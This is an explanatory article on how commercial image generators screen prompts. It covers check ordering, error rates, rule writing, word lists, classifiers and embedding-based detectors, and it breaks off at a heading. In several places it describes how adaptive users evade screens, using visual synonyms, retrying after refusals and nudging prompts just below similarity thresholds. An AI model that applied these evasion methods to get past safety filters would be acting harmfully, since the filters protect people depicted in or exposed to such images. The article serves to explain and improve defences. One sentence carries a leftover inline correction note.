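# Safety filters in commercial text-to-image systems: how language models screen prompts and why the screening is hard to make robust

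## What a prompt screen does in an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. The companies that sell access to one, including OpenAI and Google, publish a policy on which pictures people may make with it. Their systems check each request against the policy before the generator draws anything, and any such check is called a prompt screen. The screener, the component that decides whether a request complies, may be a list of banned words, a small trained model or a large language model. OpenAI and Google also run an image check on the finished picture before the user sees it.

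### One request, from words to picture

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, for a picture of a cat dancing to music. In the system OpenAI launched in October 2023, the request goes first to GPT-4, a large language model. It was trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow instructions. GPT-4 writes the prompt for the image generator, DALL·E 3, and adds detail where the request is vague. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) shows the picture for the plain cat request next to one for a more detailed prompt, with an orange cat and calypso music, and the two pictures differ considerably. There are therefore two texts to check, the user's request and GPT-4's prompt, which may differ. If the user uploads a photo of their cat to edit, there is also a picture to check.

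The generator cannot work on words directly, so a text encoder first converts the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the encoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, marks where the prompt begins and ends, pads it to a fixed length and outputs a table of numbers. A safety check can also use these numbers instead of the words, as the defence proposed in the paper does.

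DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion then draw the image. Both are diffusion models, trained to remove noise from images. Generation starts from random noise. At each step, a neural network estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the system removes some of it. To make the result follow the text, the network makes this estimate twice, once with the embeddings and once without, and the system multiplies the difference between the two, typically by 7.5. After the last step, a decoder turns the result into a visible picture of a cat. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different cat each time.

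The image check comes last. In Imagen, one of Google's generators, a blocked prompt produces an error message, while a blocked picture is missing from the batch, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. A user can therefore tell which check caused the block.

OpenAI built its version of this arrangement in stages. DALL·E 2, previewed in April 2022, had no chat model in front. If its filters flagged a prompt, the system made no image, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page. In 2023, DALL·E 3 put GPT-4 in front and kept word lists and classifiers behind it. (A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into fixed categories. It usually outputs a score, and the operator sets the score at which the system blocks.) In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation inside the chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*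 (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. OpenAI can still run checks at the same points, because the chat model has to call an image tool and filters can stop that call.

In the same 2025 system, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers) already monitored finished pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the monitor also covered input text and images. That release can also search the web while it prepares a picture, so the generator may now work from material that the user never typed.

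### What the screen has to predict

A prompt screen can enforce a few rules by checking the words alone. For example, OpenAI's systems refuse requests for a picture in the style of a living artist, so the screen only needs to look for such an artist's name in the prompt. Most rules, however, restrict what the picture shows, such as sexual deepfakes or, in certain contexts, photorealistic gore. To enforce these, the screen must predict from the prompt whether the picture will break the policy, before the picture exists.

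In symbols, let *x* be the request and let *V* equal 1 if the resulting picture violates the policy and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is

*q*(*x*) = P(*V* = 1 | *x*),

the probability of a violation given the request. It is a probability and not a plain yes or no because the chat model may word its prompt in different ways and the generator starts from random noise. An ideal screen would refuse whenever *q*(*x*) exceeded a threshold that the provider had chosen. Real screeners only approximate this. A word list, for instance, treats *q* as 1 when a banned word appears and as 0 otherwise.

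Because *q* depends on the generator as well as the words, the right answer for a given request can change when a provider switches generators, even if the screen stays the same.

A prompt screen can wrongly predict whether a picture will be safe, in either direction, even when nobody is trying to fool it. While building a classifier for DALL·E 3's pictures, OpenAI first labelled images by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. These labels were unreliable because flagged prompts could still produce safe pictures. In the other direction, an early version of the generator occasionally produced a suggestive image from an innocent description of a picnic in the park.

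### Counting the errors

A prompt screen can err by letting through a violating request (a missed harm) or by refusing a request that the policy allows (an over-refusal). In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* addressed both errors, describing filters that blocked violating prompts more effectively "while still allowing creative expression".

Take 10,000 invented requests, of which 100 violate the policy:

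| | Screen refuses | Screen allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request violates the policy | 90 | 10 (missed harms) | 100 |
| Request complies with the policy | 198 (over-refusals) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violating requests that the screen catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that it refuses, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of refusals that were right, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the screen's refusals are therefore wrong, even though it catches 90% of violations and refuses only 2% of permitted requests.

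The reason is that violations are rare. If *r* is recall, *f* the false refusal rate and *p* the share of all requests that violate the policy, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *p* falls from 1% to 0.1% and the screen stays the same, precision drops to about 4%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here. At *p* = 1%, the screen in the table gives the right verdict on 97.9% of requests, but a screen that never refused anything would be right on 99%.

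Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. This is a precision of about 30% for images, not prompts. Recall is unknown because Jang gave no count of violations among the unflagged images.

Recall can also mislead, because it depends on whether the evaluator labels images or requests. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI took 685 generated images that an automated grader had judged to violate the policy and found that the prompt layer would have caught 529 of them, a recall of 77.2%. This figure leaves out forbidden requests that produced harmless images. An evaluator who labelled the requests would get a different recall for the same screen, and the two figures would not be comparable.

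A provider can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. In 2025 OpenAI used a classifier to judge whether uploaded photographs showed children, and tuned it to label doubtful cases as "child". OpenAI reported a recall of 0.97 for photorealistic children at a precision of 0.80. The classifier missed few children but mistook some young-looking adults for minors. For the system as a whole, the same document reports how often each error was avoided, as "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse", so higher is better for both.

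Even small error rates matter because these services handle so many requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports usage of 4 billion images a week. If each image came from one request and nearly all requests were permitted, a 1% false refusal rate would mean roughly 40 million wrongful refusals a week.

### Three kinds of user

The error rates say nothing about who is typing, and the screen meets at least three sorts of people.

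Some users are careless. They want something harmless but word it badly, or they use an innocent phrase that the generator renders in a way they didn't intend. Qi and colleagues point out that a flat refusal or a blacked-out image serves these users poorly, since they meant no harm and most of what they wanted was fine.

Other users ask openly for forbidden content. These prompts are the easiest to screen because they state what the user wants, and a competent screen should catch nearly all of them. The screen has succeeded if the user gives up after the refusal.

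Prompts are hard to screen when the user adapts after a refusal. The user learns something from each verdict about what the screen blocks, then tries again with different wording. A request worded to pass the screen and still produce a forbidden picture is called an adversarial prompt. Some adversarial prompts use what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words that yield a picture resembling a forbidden one. Such a prompt can look the same as a careless user's. OpenAI distinguishes the two by intent, since someone using a visual synonym wants the forbidden picture and the writer of the picnic prompt does not.

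Robustness concerns this third person. Qi and colleagues define it as the ability to resist various kinds of attack, particularly kinds that were absent from the defence's training data. High recall on a fixed list of bad prompts does not establish robustness, partly because a person can keep trying. If a screen misses 10% of violating requests, as in the table, and each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For twenty attempts it is about 88%. Independence is a crude assumption. Near-identical wordings tend to get the same verdict, which makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed, but people also learn from refusals. Either way, the miss rate for a single request is a poor guide to the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed.

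### Why screen prompts when one can check pictures

Screening prompts has two advantages over generating every image and judging the results, which a provider could in principle do if its policy is mostly about pictures. It saves the cost of computing images that would be refused, and it prevents the creation of material that should not exist even for the second it takes to delete it. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. OpenAI says it blocks prompts to prevent disallowed content before it exists.

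Screening the prompt also saves time, since a refusal reaches the user without the wait for a picture. But the savings in time and compute depend on the screener. A word list takes almost no time, whereas OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists time and compute among the limitations of a model that reasons through a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's recent launches (the figure is not specific to images). In some other domains, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces the compute needed by running small, fast classifiers first and passing only what they flag to the reasoning model. Screening speed is becoming more important for images, because the fastest version of Images 2.6 can draw a picture in as little as six seconds, and a slow screener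 would take up a noticeable part of the wait.

I think the strongest argument for reading the prompt is that it contains evidence of the user's intent that the image lacks.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "The prompt also carries evidence of intent that the picture lacks."]

OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral context. A picture of the symbol alone may look the same whether it is meant for a history lesson or a recruitment poster, and often only the request shows which. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a monitor that the company trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as the policy.

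The Images 2.0 test gives some idea of what reading the prompt adds. The image check missed 60 of the 685 violating images, about 9%, and only the prompt layer caught them. OpenAI does not break those 60 down, so some may be pictures whose harm was clear only from the prompt, and others may be mistakes by the image check.

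## The order of checks, from DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT Images 2.5

When OpenAI put DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT, it used five safeguards: refusals by the chat model, classifiers on the text, lists of banned words, rewriting of the prompt, and classifiers on the finished picture. OpenAI lists them in the system card, a document describing a model's risks and safeguards, but does not fully state the order in which they run. Part of the order follows from what each safeguard acts on, but anyone copying the design would have to guess the rest.

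### DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT

A user might ask by name for a picture of a famous tennis player drinking a well-known brand of cola on a beach. In October 2023 OpenAI tried to prevent all pictures of public figures and wanted branded objects drawn generically.

GPT-4 receives the request first, along with the rest of the conversation. If the user said earlier that the picture should humiliate somebody, that statement is part of GPT-4's input. GPT-4 can decline to write a prompt for the generator, and then no picture is made. ChatGPT already refused some sensitive topics in text conversations, and OpenAI added refusals for public figures after an early trial.

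Classifiers also check the messages that pass between the user and ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the example of its existing Moderation API, a general-purpose text classifier. If a classifier flags a message, the user gets a refusal. This kind of classifier checks text against OpenAI's usage policy and has no information about what DALL·E 3 tends to draw. It would probably pass the tennis request, since a person drinking cola on a beach isn't hateful, sexual or violent.

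The blocklists are cruder but more useful for this request. OpenAI compiled these lists of text in various categories from its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and results from early users. They include the names of specific public figures, and OpenAI also planned a list of living artists. If the tennis player's name is on the list, the match is certain and takes almost no computing.

OpenAI does not say whether it checks the user's words or GPT-4's prompt against its blocklists. Checking the user's words would block the tennis request, even though GPT-4 could have removed the name and written an acceptable prompt. Checking GPT-4's prompt would let the rewritten request through and catch only names that GPT-4 had left in or added. A developer could check both texts, rewriting the request if the user's words match the list and refusing it if the final prompt does.

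Rewriting can change a request instead of blocking it. GPT-4 might turn the tennis player into "a professional tennis player" and the cola into a plain red can. OpenAI also tried adding a second language model to revise the prompts again. This setup did better on a test of how well prompts described people, but OpenAI launched without it, citing delay as one reason.

The image classifiers run last. They check the generated picture and can block it. When the classifier for sexual content flags a picture, the system can also send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a special setting, and the classifier then steers the generator away from sexual content. The user may therefore receive the second attempt.

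OpenAI also built a safeguard into the generator itself by removing the most explicit sexual and violent images, and some hate symbols, from the training data. It loosened the broad filters it had used for DALL·E 2, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and made the model worse at drawing them. It added narrower filters for the worst material. The early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, so OpenAI could not rely on filtering the training data alone.

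OpenAI says it uses several layers because testers could get forbidden pictures with visual synonyms. A classifier that looks for harmful text finds little in such a prompt. A language model may work out what the prompt describes, and an image classifier can catch the result regardless of the wording.

### The public-figure tests

OpenAI published the share of DALL·E 3 requests refused at different stages only for public figures. In the early trial, it found about 3,500 images of public figures across more than 100,000 requests, a share it gives as less than 2.6%. Some came from prompts that named nobody. OpenAI responded by adding the chat refusals, extending the blocklist and building an image classifier for public figures. It then tested the system on two sets of 500 prompts.

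GPT-4 wrote one set of prompts, each asking for a picture of a public figure. OpenAI ran these prompts with the safeguards switched on. A classifier then picked out the images with faces, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images identified the people, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early system and in none from the launch system.

The 2.5% is surprisingly low, given that OpenAI also writes that the early version could reliably draw public figures on direct request. Most likely, the early system's safeguards already stopped or rewrote most of these prompts. If so, the drop from 2.5% to none measures only how much the added safeguards helped in easy cases, where users openly state what they want.

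The other set came from the early trial. OpenAI chose 500 prompts that it had found likely to produce public figures, though many did not ask for one so explicitly. For the launch system it reported these outcomes, to which the last column adds the number of prompts each share would imply:

| Outcome | Share | Prompts, if the share is of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 169 |
| The image component refused | 29.0% | 145 |
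| The picture showed a public figure | about 0.7% | 3.5 |
| The picture showed no public figure | the remainder (36.5%) | 182.5 |

Any share of 500 prompts must be a multiple of 0.2%. The two refusal rates are, but the 0.7% is not, and neither is the 2.5% from the synthetic prompts, which would be 12.5 prompts. OpenAI may have rounded loosely. But elsewhere in the card it says these evaluations take the prompts that were not refused and measure the percentage of images with a public figure. One prompt can yield several images, so the refusal rates may count prompts while the public-figure rates count images.

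The share of images that showed a public figure depends on the denominator of the 0.7% figure, which is unclear from the card. If 0.7% is a share of all 500 prompts, of which 37.2% produced an image, then about 1.9% of the images (0.7 / 37.2) showed a public figure. If it is a share of the images, the rate is 0.7%.

The zero on the synthetic prompts has a similar problem. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent images, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 0.6% for 500 images and 3% for 100. OpenAI does not report how many images the launch system produced from the 500 prompts, and a system that refuses more requests leaves fewer images to count.

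OpenAI relied on more than the chat model to refuse prompts. ChatGPT passed 331 of the 500 prompts from early use, and the image component refused 145 of those, or 44%. OpenAI gives the image classifier as an example of what refused prompts at that second stage but does not say whether anything else did, so it is unclear how many pictures the system drew and then discarded. OpenAI also did not report how many of the 314 refusals across both stages were mistakes. It had chosen the prompts based on the pictures they tended to produce, so some of the users may not have wanted a public figure.

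### GPT-4o image generation

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator, though users could still reach the old one through a separate tool, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's documentation of the new system is clearer about the order of checks because it specifies when each one runs.

The chat model can refuse to start image generation. If it calls the image tool, text and image classifiers check the call, and if they flag it, the tool does not draw. OpenAI calls this prompt blocking. After the tool draws a picture, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model check it, a step OpenAI calls output blocking. OpenAI trained the reasoning model, which accepts both images and text, specifically to apply its content policies.

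OpenAI no longer lists prompt rewriting and blocklists among its safeguards, but it may still use them. For example, it still refuses requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and doesn't say which component enforces this.

Uploaded images needed separate checks because the new generator could edit photographs. OpenAI compares every upload with known child sexual abuse material, using software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. It rejects any confirmed match, bans the account and reports the case to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. A Thorn classifier looks for abuse images that are not yet in the database of known material. At launch, OpenAI barred users from editing photographs of children and enforced the rule with the classifier mentioned earlier. These checks apply to outside developers' products as well as to OpenAI's own.

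At the same time, OpenAI stopped trying to block all pictures of adult public figures. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors, and material that broke its other rules, such as those on erotic or hateful images. Public figures could also ask OpenAI not to allow pictures of them. A picture of the tennis player drinking cola is now allowed unless she has opted out, so finding her name in a prompt is no longer enough to decide whether to block it. The screen also has to assess what the picture would show her doing, which a word list can't do.

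In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post from launch week, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described the wider change as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. More precise rules require more context to apply, which helps explain why OpenAI gave language models more of the screening work from then on.

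It is unclear how much of the prompt screening a reasoning model did in March 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, text and image classifiers checked the prompt, and the reasoning model checked the finished picture. In the launch announcement, however, which survives as a copy in Diffus' *OpenAI's GPT Image 1*, OpenAI wrote that it had trained a reasoning model to work directly from written safety specifications, and that this model, together with existing techniques, let it moderate both input text and output images. OpenAI had also used the model during development to find ambiguities in its policies.

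### Images 2.0 and Images 2.5

OpenAI opened the new generator to outside developers in April 2025 and released version 1.5 that December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Images 2.0 followed in April 2026, with safeguards that build on those of version 1.5.

OpenAI divides the Images 2.0 safeguards into upstream refusals and downstream blocking. Upstream, safety classifiers check requests before they reach the generator, and the system refuses any they flag. Downstream, a reasoning model checks all text and images sent to the image tool. If it finds a violation, the tool does not generate an image. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

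Using one model to check both the request and the generated picture means OpenAI only has to change how a rule is interpreted in one place. But if the model misinterprets a rule or doesn't recognise a symbol, it may make the same mistake in both checks. The upstream classifiers offer some protection, provided that they make different mistakes.

OpenAI listed the chat model's own refusals separately in 2025 but does not do so here. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons before it generates an image. OpenAI trained the model in that mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. This serves some of the same purpose as prompt rewriting did for DALL·E 3, but it happens inside the system that prepares the image.

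OpenAI also extended the checks to biological weapons. The generator could produce dense, legible text, including in diagrams and infographics. A bioweapons expert examined test images and judged a few accurate enough to give a novice some help. OpenAI therefore wrote an image version of its biological safety policy and had the reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. A screener for such a generator has to assess the information a picture would contain as well as the scene it would show.

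Images 2.5 followed in September 2026. At launch, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that the release built on existing safeguards, with checks on prompts and images. The system card describes three changes.

The main change is to the upstream check. OpenAI previously described "safety text classifiers" and now describes "safety prompts" and policy checks based on large language models. An LLM appears to judge the request by following written instructions. A provider can revise such instructions without collecting labelled examples and training a new classifier, which is useful when rules change often. OpenAI does not say which language model it uses or how much of the conversation that model receives. It also has not published a comparison of the new check with the old classifiers on the same requests.

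OpenAI also trained the downstream monitor to reason about intent, as mentioned earlier, where the card for Images 2.0 names only content policies.

The third change is that the system now analyses an uploaded image and the prompt together when a user requests an edit. Suppose a user uploads an ordinary photo of a colleague and asks for handcuffs and a police car in the background. The photo is harmless by itself, and the prompt would be harmless if applied to a cartoon burglar, but together they could produce a convincing fake arrest. In the notation used earlier, the request *x* consists of a text *t* and an image *i*, and the screen needs the probability of a violation given both, P(*V* = 1 | *t*, *i*). It cannot calculate this from separate scores for *t* and *i*, however accurate they are.

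The table summarises the four systems.

| System | Before the request goes to the generator | On the text and images sent to it | On the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Chat model can refuse or rewrite; classifiers check messages | Blocklists on text (exact position not stated) | Image classifiers, which can block or trigger a second attempt |
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Chat model can refuse | Text and image classifiers; separate checks on uploads | Reasoning model and child-abuse classifiers |
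| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Safety classifiers | Reasoning model | The same reasoning model |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | LLM screener | Reasoning model that also considers intent; joint analysis of prompt and uploaded image | The same reasoning model |

OpenAI followed Images 2.5 with Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the newer model.

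All of these descriptions come from OpenAI. An outsider can send requests and record the refusals, but cannot see which model made a decision or what instructions it followed. OpenAI withholds the blocklists, the thresholds and the full instructions to its screeners. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published blocklist would tell people which words to avoid, but that reason hardly applies to overall rates of over-refusal. OpenAI published such rates for GPT-4o image generation in 2025. Its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain none, so a reader cannot tell whether the newer screens get their safety results partly by refusing more permitted requests.

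### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft sold access to DALL·E 3 through Azure, its cloud service, and arranged the checks in a different order. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a language model first rewrites the prompt to improve the picture and add safety guidance. A content filter then checks the prompt and, where applicable, the generated picture. If the filter blocks something, the customer learns the category and the severity. Customers could not switch off or customise the rewriting.

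Azure also returned the rewritten prompt with the picture, so a customer who got a strange picture could see whether the rewriting had caused it. In Microsoft's example, the rewriter added a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier to a harmless request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline.

Microsoft does not specify whether the filter checks the original prompt, the rewritten one or both. If it checks only the rewritten one, a violent request that the rewriter has toned down passes, and the user gets a mild picture instead of a refusal. That is a good result for someone who worded a request carelessly, but the filter has no record of the violent request, which the provider might want if the same account keeps making them. Checking both prompts and storing both verdicts would keep that record, but it would require running the filter twice.

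Nobody can test the Azure arrangement any more, because Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on March 4, 2026, and existing deployments no longer work. OpenAI retired the model from its own API on May 12 and shut down the first GPT image model on October 23. Microsoft now directs customers to the GPT image models. Azure's prompt transformation is not available for those that do not return a rewritten prompt, so a developer following an older Azure guide may expect a rewriting step that no longer exists.

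Google publishes less about the order of its checks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists safeguards that begin before any user types a request: filtering the training data, further training on examples, and reinforcement learning, in which feedback from people and automated critics rewards better behaviour. The list ends with "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Google DeepMind doesn't give the order of the filters or their catch rates.

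It does describe the testing, in which specialist teams look for weaknesses and evaluators from outside the development team assess safety separately. It also describes the policy categories, which include sexual content, hate speech and harassment, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The last category makes more sense for a chatbot than for a traditional image generator, but Gemini 3 Pro Image can make infographics, which can contain bad medical advice.

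Google's guidelines for Imagen, described earlier, say a little more about filtering, but neither Google document gives enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of checks. Microsoft's page gives the sequence but no error rates. Of the three companies, OpenAI has published the most complete descriptions, along with test results, though it chose the prompts and graded the results itself.

### The same generator in an app and in an API

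OpenAI warned in 2023 that DALL·E 3's safeguards sometimes differed between ChatGPT and the API (application programming interface), which lets developers' software send requests to the model directly. The two could therefore give different results. The possible routes to the model have since become easier to distinguish.

OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two ways for developers to generate images. With the Responses API, the developer sends the request to a chat model such as GPT-6 Astra, which then calls the image tool, much as in ChatGPT. With the Image API, the developer sends the prompt directly to a chosen image generator, so no chat model can refuse it first. OpenAI says that it filters all prompts and generated images, but it does not say whether the upstream LLM screener for Images 2.5 works the same way on both routes.

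The routes also differ in how much context is available to a screener. In a conversation, a user can ask for a picture and then type "now make it look realistic", which is harmless if the picture is a cartoon of a cat but possibly harmful if it is a political caricature. The Responses API can carry earlier messages and images forward, so a screener can use them to judge the request. When a single prompt is sent to the Image API, the screener may have only that sentence and any attached image.

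It makes sense to guard ChatGPT and the API differently. In ChatGPT, OpenAI deals with the user directly and can apply stricter limits to someone it believes is under 18. In the API, a developer stands between OpenAI and the user and may know much better who that user is. A tool for professional illustrators and a homework app for children need different limits even if they use the same generator, so OpenAI lets developers adjust one of its filter settings. The standard level, "auto", tries to limit some content that may be unsuitable for young people, while "low" filters less strictly. OpenAI may also require an organisation to verify its identity before using the models.

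Developers therefore take on part of the screening. The developer of a children's app may want to add a stricter check before OpenAI's, because the standard setting is the same for every kind of app. In an app for illustrators, the "low" setting may reduce over-refusals, but OpenAI does not publish how much over-refusals or missed harmful requests change between the two settings, so the developer has to measure both.

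When a request is blocked, the error can include the stage (input or output) and a broad category, such as harassment or violence. OpenAI deliberately leaves out its internal labels and scores, and it advises developers to log the details and show users a generic message. This makes probing harder, since a user who learned the exact category and stage after each attempt could adjust the wording more efficiently. But it also means that users who worded something badly get little help in fixing it. OpenAI's sample code includes mild hints to help them, such as a suggestion to remove abusive language and concentrate on neutral visual details.

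In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complained that the API for Images 2.0 rejected requests that ChatGPT always accepted, even though the API was on "low", its less strict setting. In the reported case, the developer asked for six images at once and received only an error. ChatGPT may have reworded the request before the filters checked it, or the filters themselves may have differed. Asking for six images may also have made an error more likely, if one bad image is enough to fail the whole batch. One complaint isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A developer can narrow them down by sending the same permitted and forbidden prompts through each route, one image at a time, and recording the stage of every block.

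## Choosing the rules and the screener

A developer who adds a check in front of OpenAI's has to decide which rules to enforce and what kind of screener to use. The rules come first because they narrow the choice of screener. For example, a word list can enforce a ban on a name but not a ban on deception.

### From an aim to questions

"No deceptive images of real people" is an aim. Two careful reviewers could both support it and still disagree about a painted caricature of a senator. A screener needs narrower questions, and the request has to contain some evidence for answering each one. One workable set is:

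- Does the request identify a real person, by name, by description or through an uploaded photo?
- Would an ordinary viewer take the picture for a photograph of something that happened?
- Is the event invented?
- Would anything visible in the picture, such as a caption or an impossible setting, give the invention away?

A request breaks the rule when the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. The rule therefore doesn't need separate exceptions for art, fiction or news. Art is allowed if it doesn't look like a photograph, and fiction is allowed if its characters aren't real people. A news editor can get a picture for a story about faked arrests if the word "fake" is written across it.

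Medical context matters more for the rules on nudity and gore, where the policy's author has to decide whether it makes a picture acceptable. OpenAI listed nudity in a medical context among the harmful pictures that early versions of DALL·E 3 produced, but a company that supplies medical schools might allow it.

As far as possible, an exception should depend on what the picture will show, not on the purpose the user gives. Anyone can type "for a news article", and doing so leaves the picture unchanged, but a label visible in the picture protects the viewer even if the user lied.

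### The rules OpenAI wrote for DALL·E 3

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces the instructions that ChatGPT's language model received for writing image prompts. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but different accounts produced the same wording. Two of the rules turn broad aims into fairly precise tests:

| | Public figures | Artists |
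|---|---|---|
| Test | The request names or hints at a specific person, even with a misspelled name | The artist's last work is less than 100 years old |
| Exception | The name appears only as lettering in the picture | Older artists, such as Van Gogh |
| Action | Suggest other ideas, or substitute a generic description | Replace the name with three adjectives, a movement and a medium |

The artist rule relies on a date that anyone can look up, which avoids the hard question of whether a picture takes unfairly from someone's work. In its public system card, OpenAI promised refusals for living artists, but the rule in the instructions also covered Picasso, who died in 1973.

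The rules on public figures and artists both contain conflicting instructions, so a screener would have to guess which to follow. Under one instruction, the model had to decline to depict public figures and recommend something else. Under a later one, it had to replace the reference without saying so and carry on. The request for a named tennis player on a beach could therefore end in either a refusal or a picture. Similarly, one passage allowed direct references to Van Gogh, but another required the model to replace the name of any creative professional. A usable rule needs to state how to tell whether it applies, what the exceptions are, what action to take, and which rule takes priority in a conflict.

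A rule can also produce a grade instead of a yes or no. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, grades prompts from 0 to 5 for sexual content and for gore, and counts gore as risky from level 2. Such a cut-off makes sense only if each level is worse than the one below it, but the gore levels don't follow that order. Level 1 is a fight or an armed attack with no described injury, level 2 covers a stabbing or torture without blood, and level 3 is only a dark atmosphere or a dangerous object that nobody is using. A gloomy forest with an axe in a tree stump therefore counts as risky, while a sword fight with no described injury does not.

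Written rules should also specify how to handle doubtful cases. When blur or an obstruction makes a picture ambiguous, Wang and colleagues label it harmless. OpenAI's classifier for uploaded photos of children instead errs on the side of identifying a person as a child, because missing a child is worse than mistaking an adult for one.

By the release of Images 2.5, OpenAI had shifted its evaluations from matching cases against a list of harm categories to estimating the real risk of a harmful picture.

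Before choosing a screener, a developer can give two reviewers the rules and the same fifty borderline requests. If the reviewers often disagree about how a rule applies, a screener has no reliable right answer to reproduce, and the developer should rewrite the rule first.

### Word lists

A word-list filter searches the prompt for banned terms. It usually normalises the text first, for instance by converting it to lower case and removing accents. Standard algorithms can then find every listed term in a single pass, however long the list is, so the check takes well under a millisecond and costs almost nothing. Anyone can add a name in a minute, and every refusal can be traced to the listed term that triggered it.

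The program matches strings and ignores their meaning, so it can block harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues used harmless prompts that include bridesmaid dresses in nude tones and a medical exercise on treating gunshot wounds. A list containing "nude" and "gunshot" would block both.

Lists also miss many prompts they should block. OpenAI's testers got pictures of public figures from DALL·E 3 by giving clues to the person's identity instead of a name. Exact matching fails on misspellings, which may be why the DALL·E 3 instructions mentioned them. A list applied to the user's own words needs entries for every language the service accepts. ChatGPT translated requests into English before sending them to DALL·E 3, so a list applied after translation needed only English terms.

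Lists therefore suit rules about a closed set of names, such as public figures who have opted out.

### Trained text classifiers

A text classifier splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network turns these into a list of numbers, *h*. The last layer computes a score,

*s* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are learned weights and *σ* is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled prompts adjusts the weights so that violating prompts score high and permitted ones score low.

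Such models can be small enough to handle a prompt in milliseconds. Wang and colleagues compared their own method with two of them. mE5, which has 282 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), correctly graded 90.7% of prompts for sexual content and 93.7% for gore, but it wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts. mBERT, which has 182 million parameters, wrongly flagged 13.1% of them.

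A classifier must be retrained on newly labelled data for each new rule, and it does worse on prompts that differ from its training data. Visual synonyms are therefore especially hard for general moderation classifiers, which were trained to recognise text that is itself abusive or explicit.

### Detectors that read the generator's embedding

A detector can screen a prompt using the embedding that the generator's text encoder has already produced. This takes little extra computation, and the detector works from the same embedding that guides image generation.

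The simplest version compares the prompt with a set *C* of forbidden concepts. If *f* is the text encoder, the rule is to block prompt *p* when

max over *c* in *C* of cos(*f*(*p*), *f*(*c*)) > *τ*,

where cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*||*b*|) is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The operator chooses the threshold *τ*. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe this rule in words, although their printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round.

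The rule is brittle because it relies on a fixed threshold. With *τ* = 0.80, the filter blocks a prompt with a similarity of 0.81 but allows a nearly identical one with 0.79. Someone who can submit many versions of a prompt can find one that keeps its meaning but scores just below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small network to move groups of harmful and harmless examples further apart, then compare the prompt with whole groups.

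Latent Guard, a defence from 2024, trained a small network on top of the generator's text encoder to place a prompt's embedding near any forbidden concept the prompt contained. This let the operator change the list of concepts without retraining. GuardT2I, also from 2024, used a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into ordinary words, which was meant to reveal the content of disguised prompts.

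### SafeGuider

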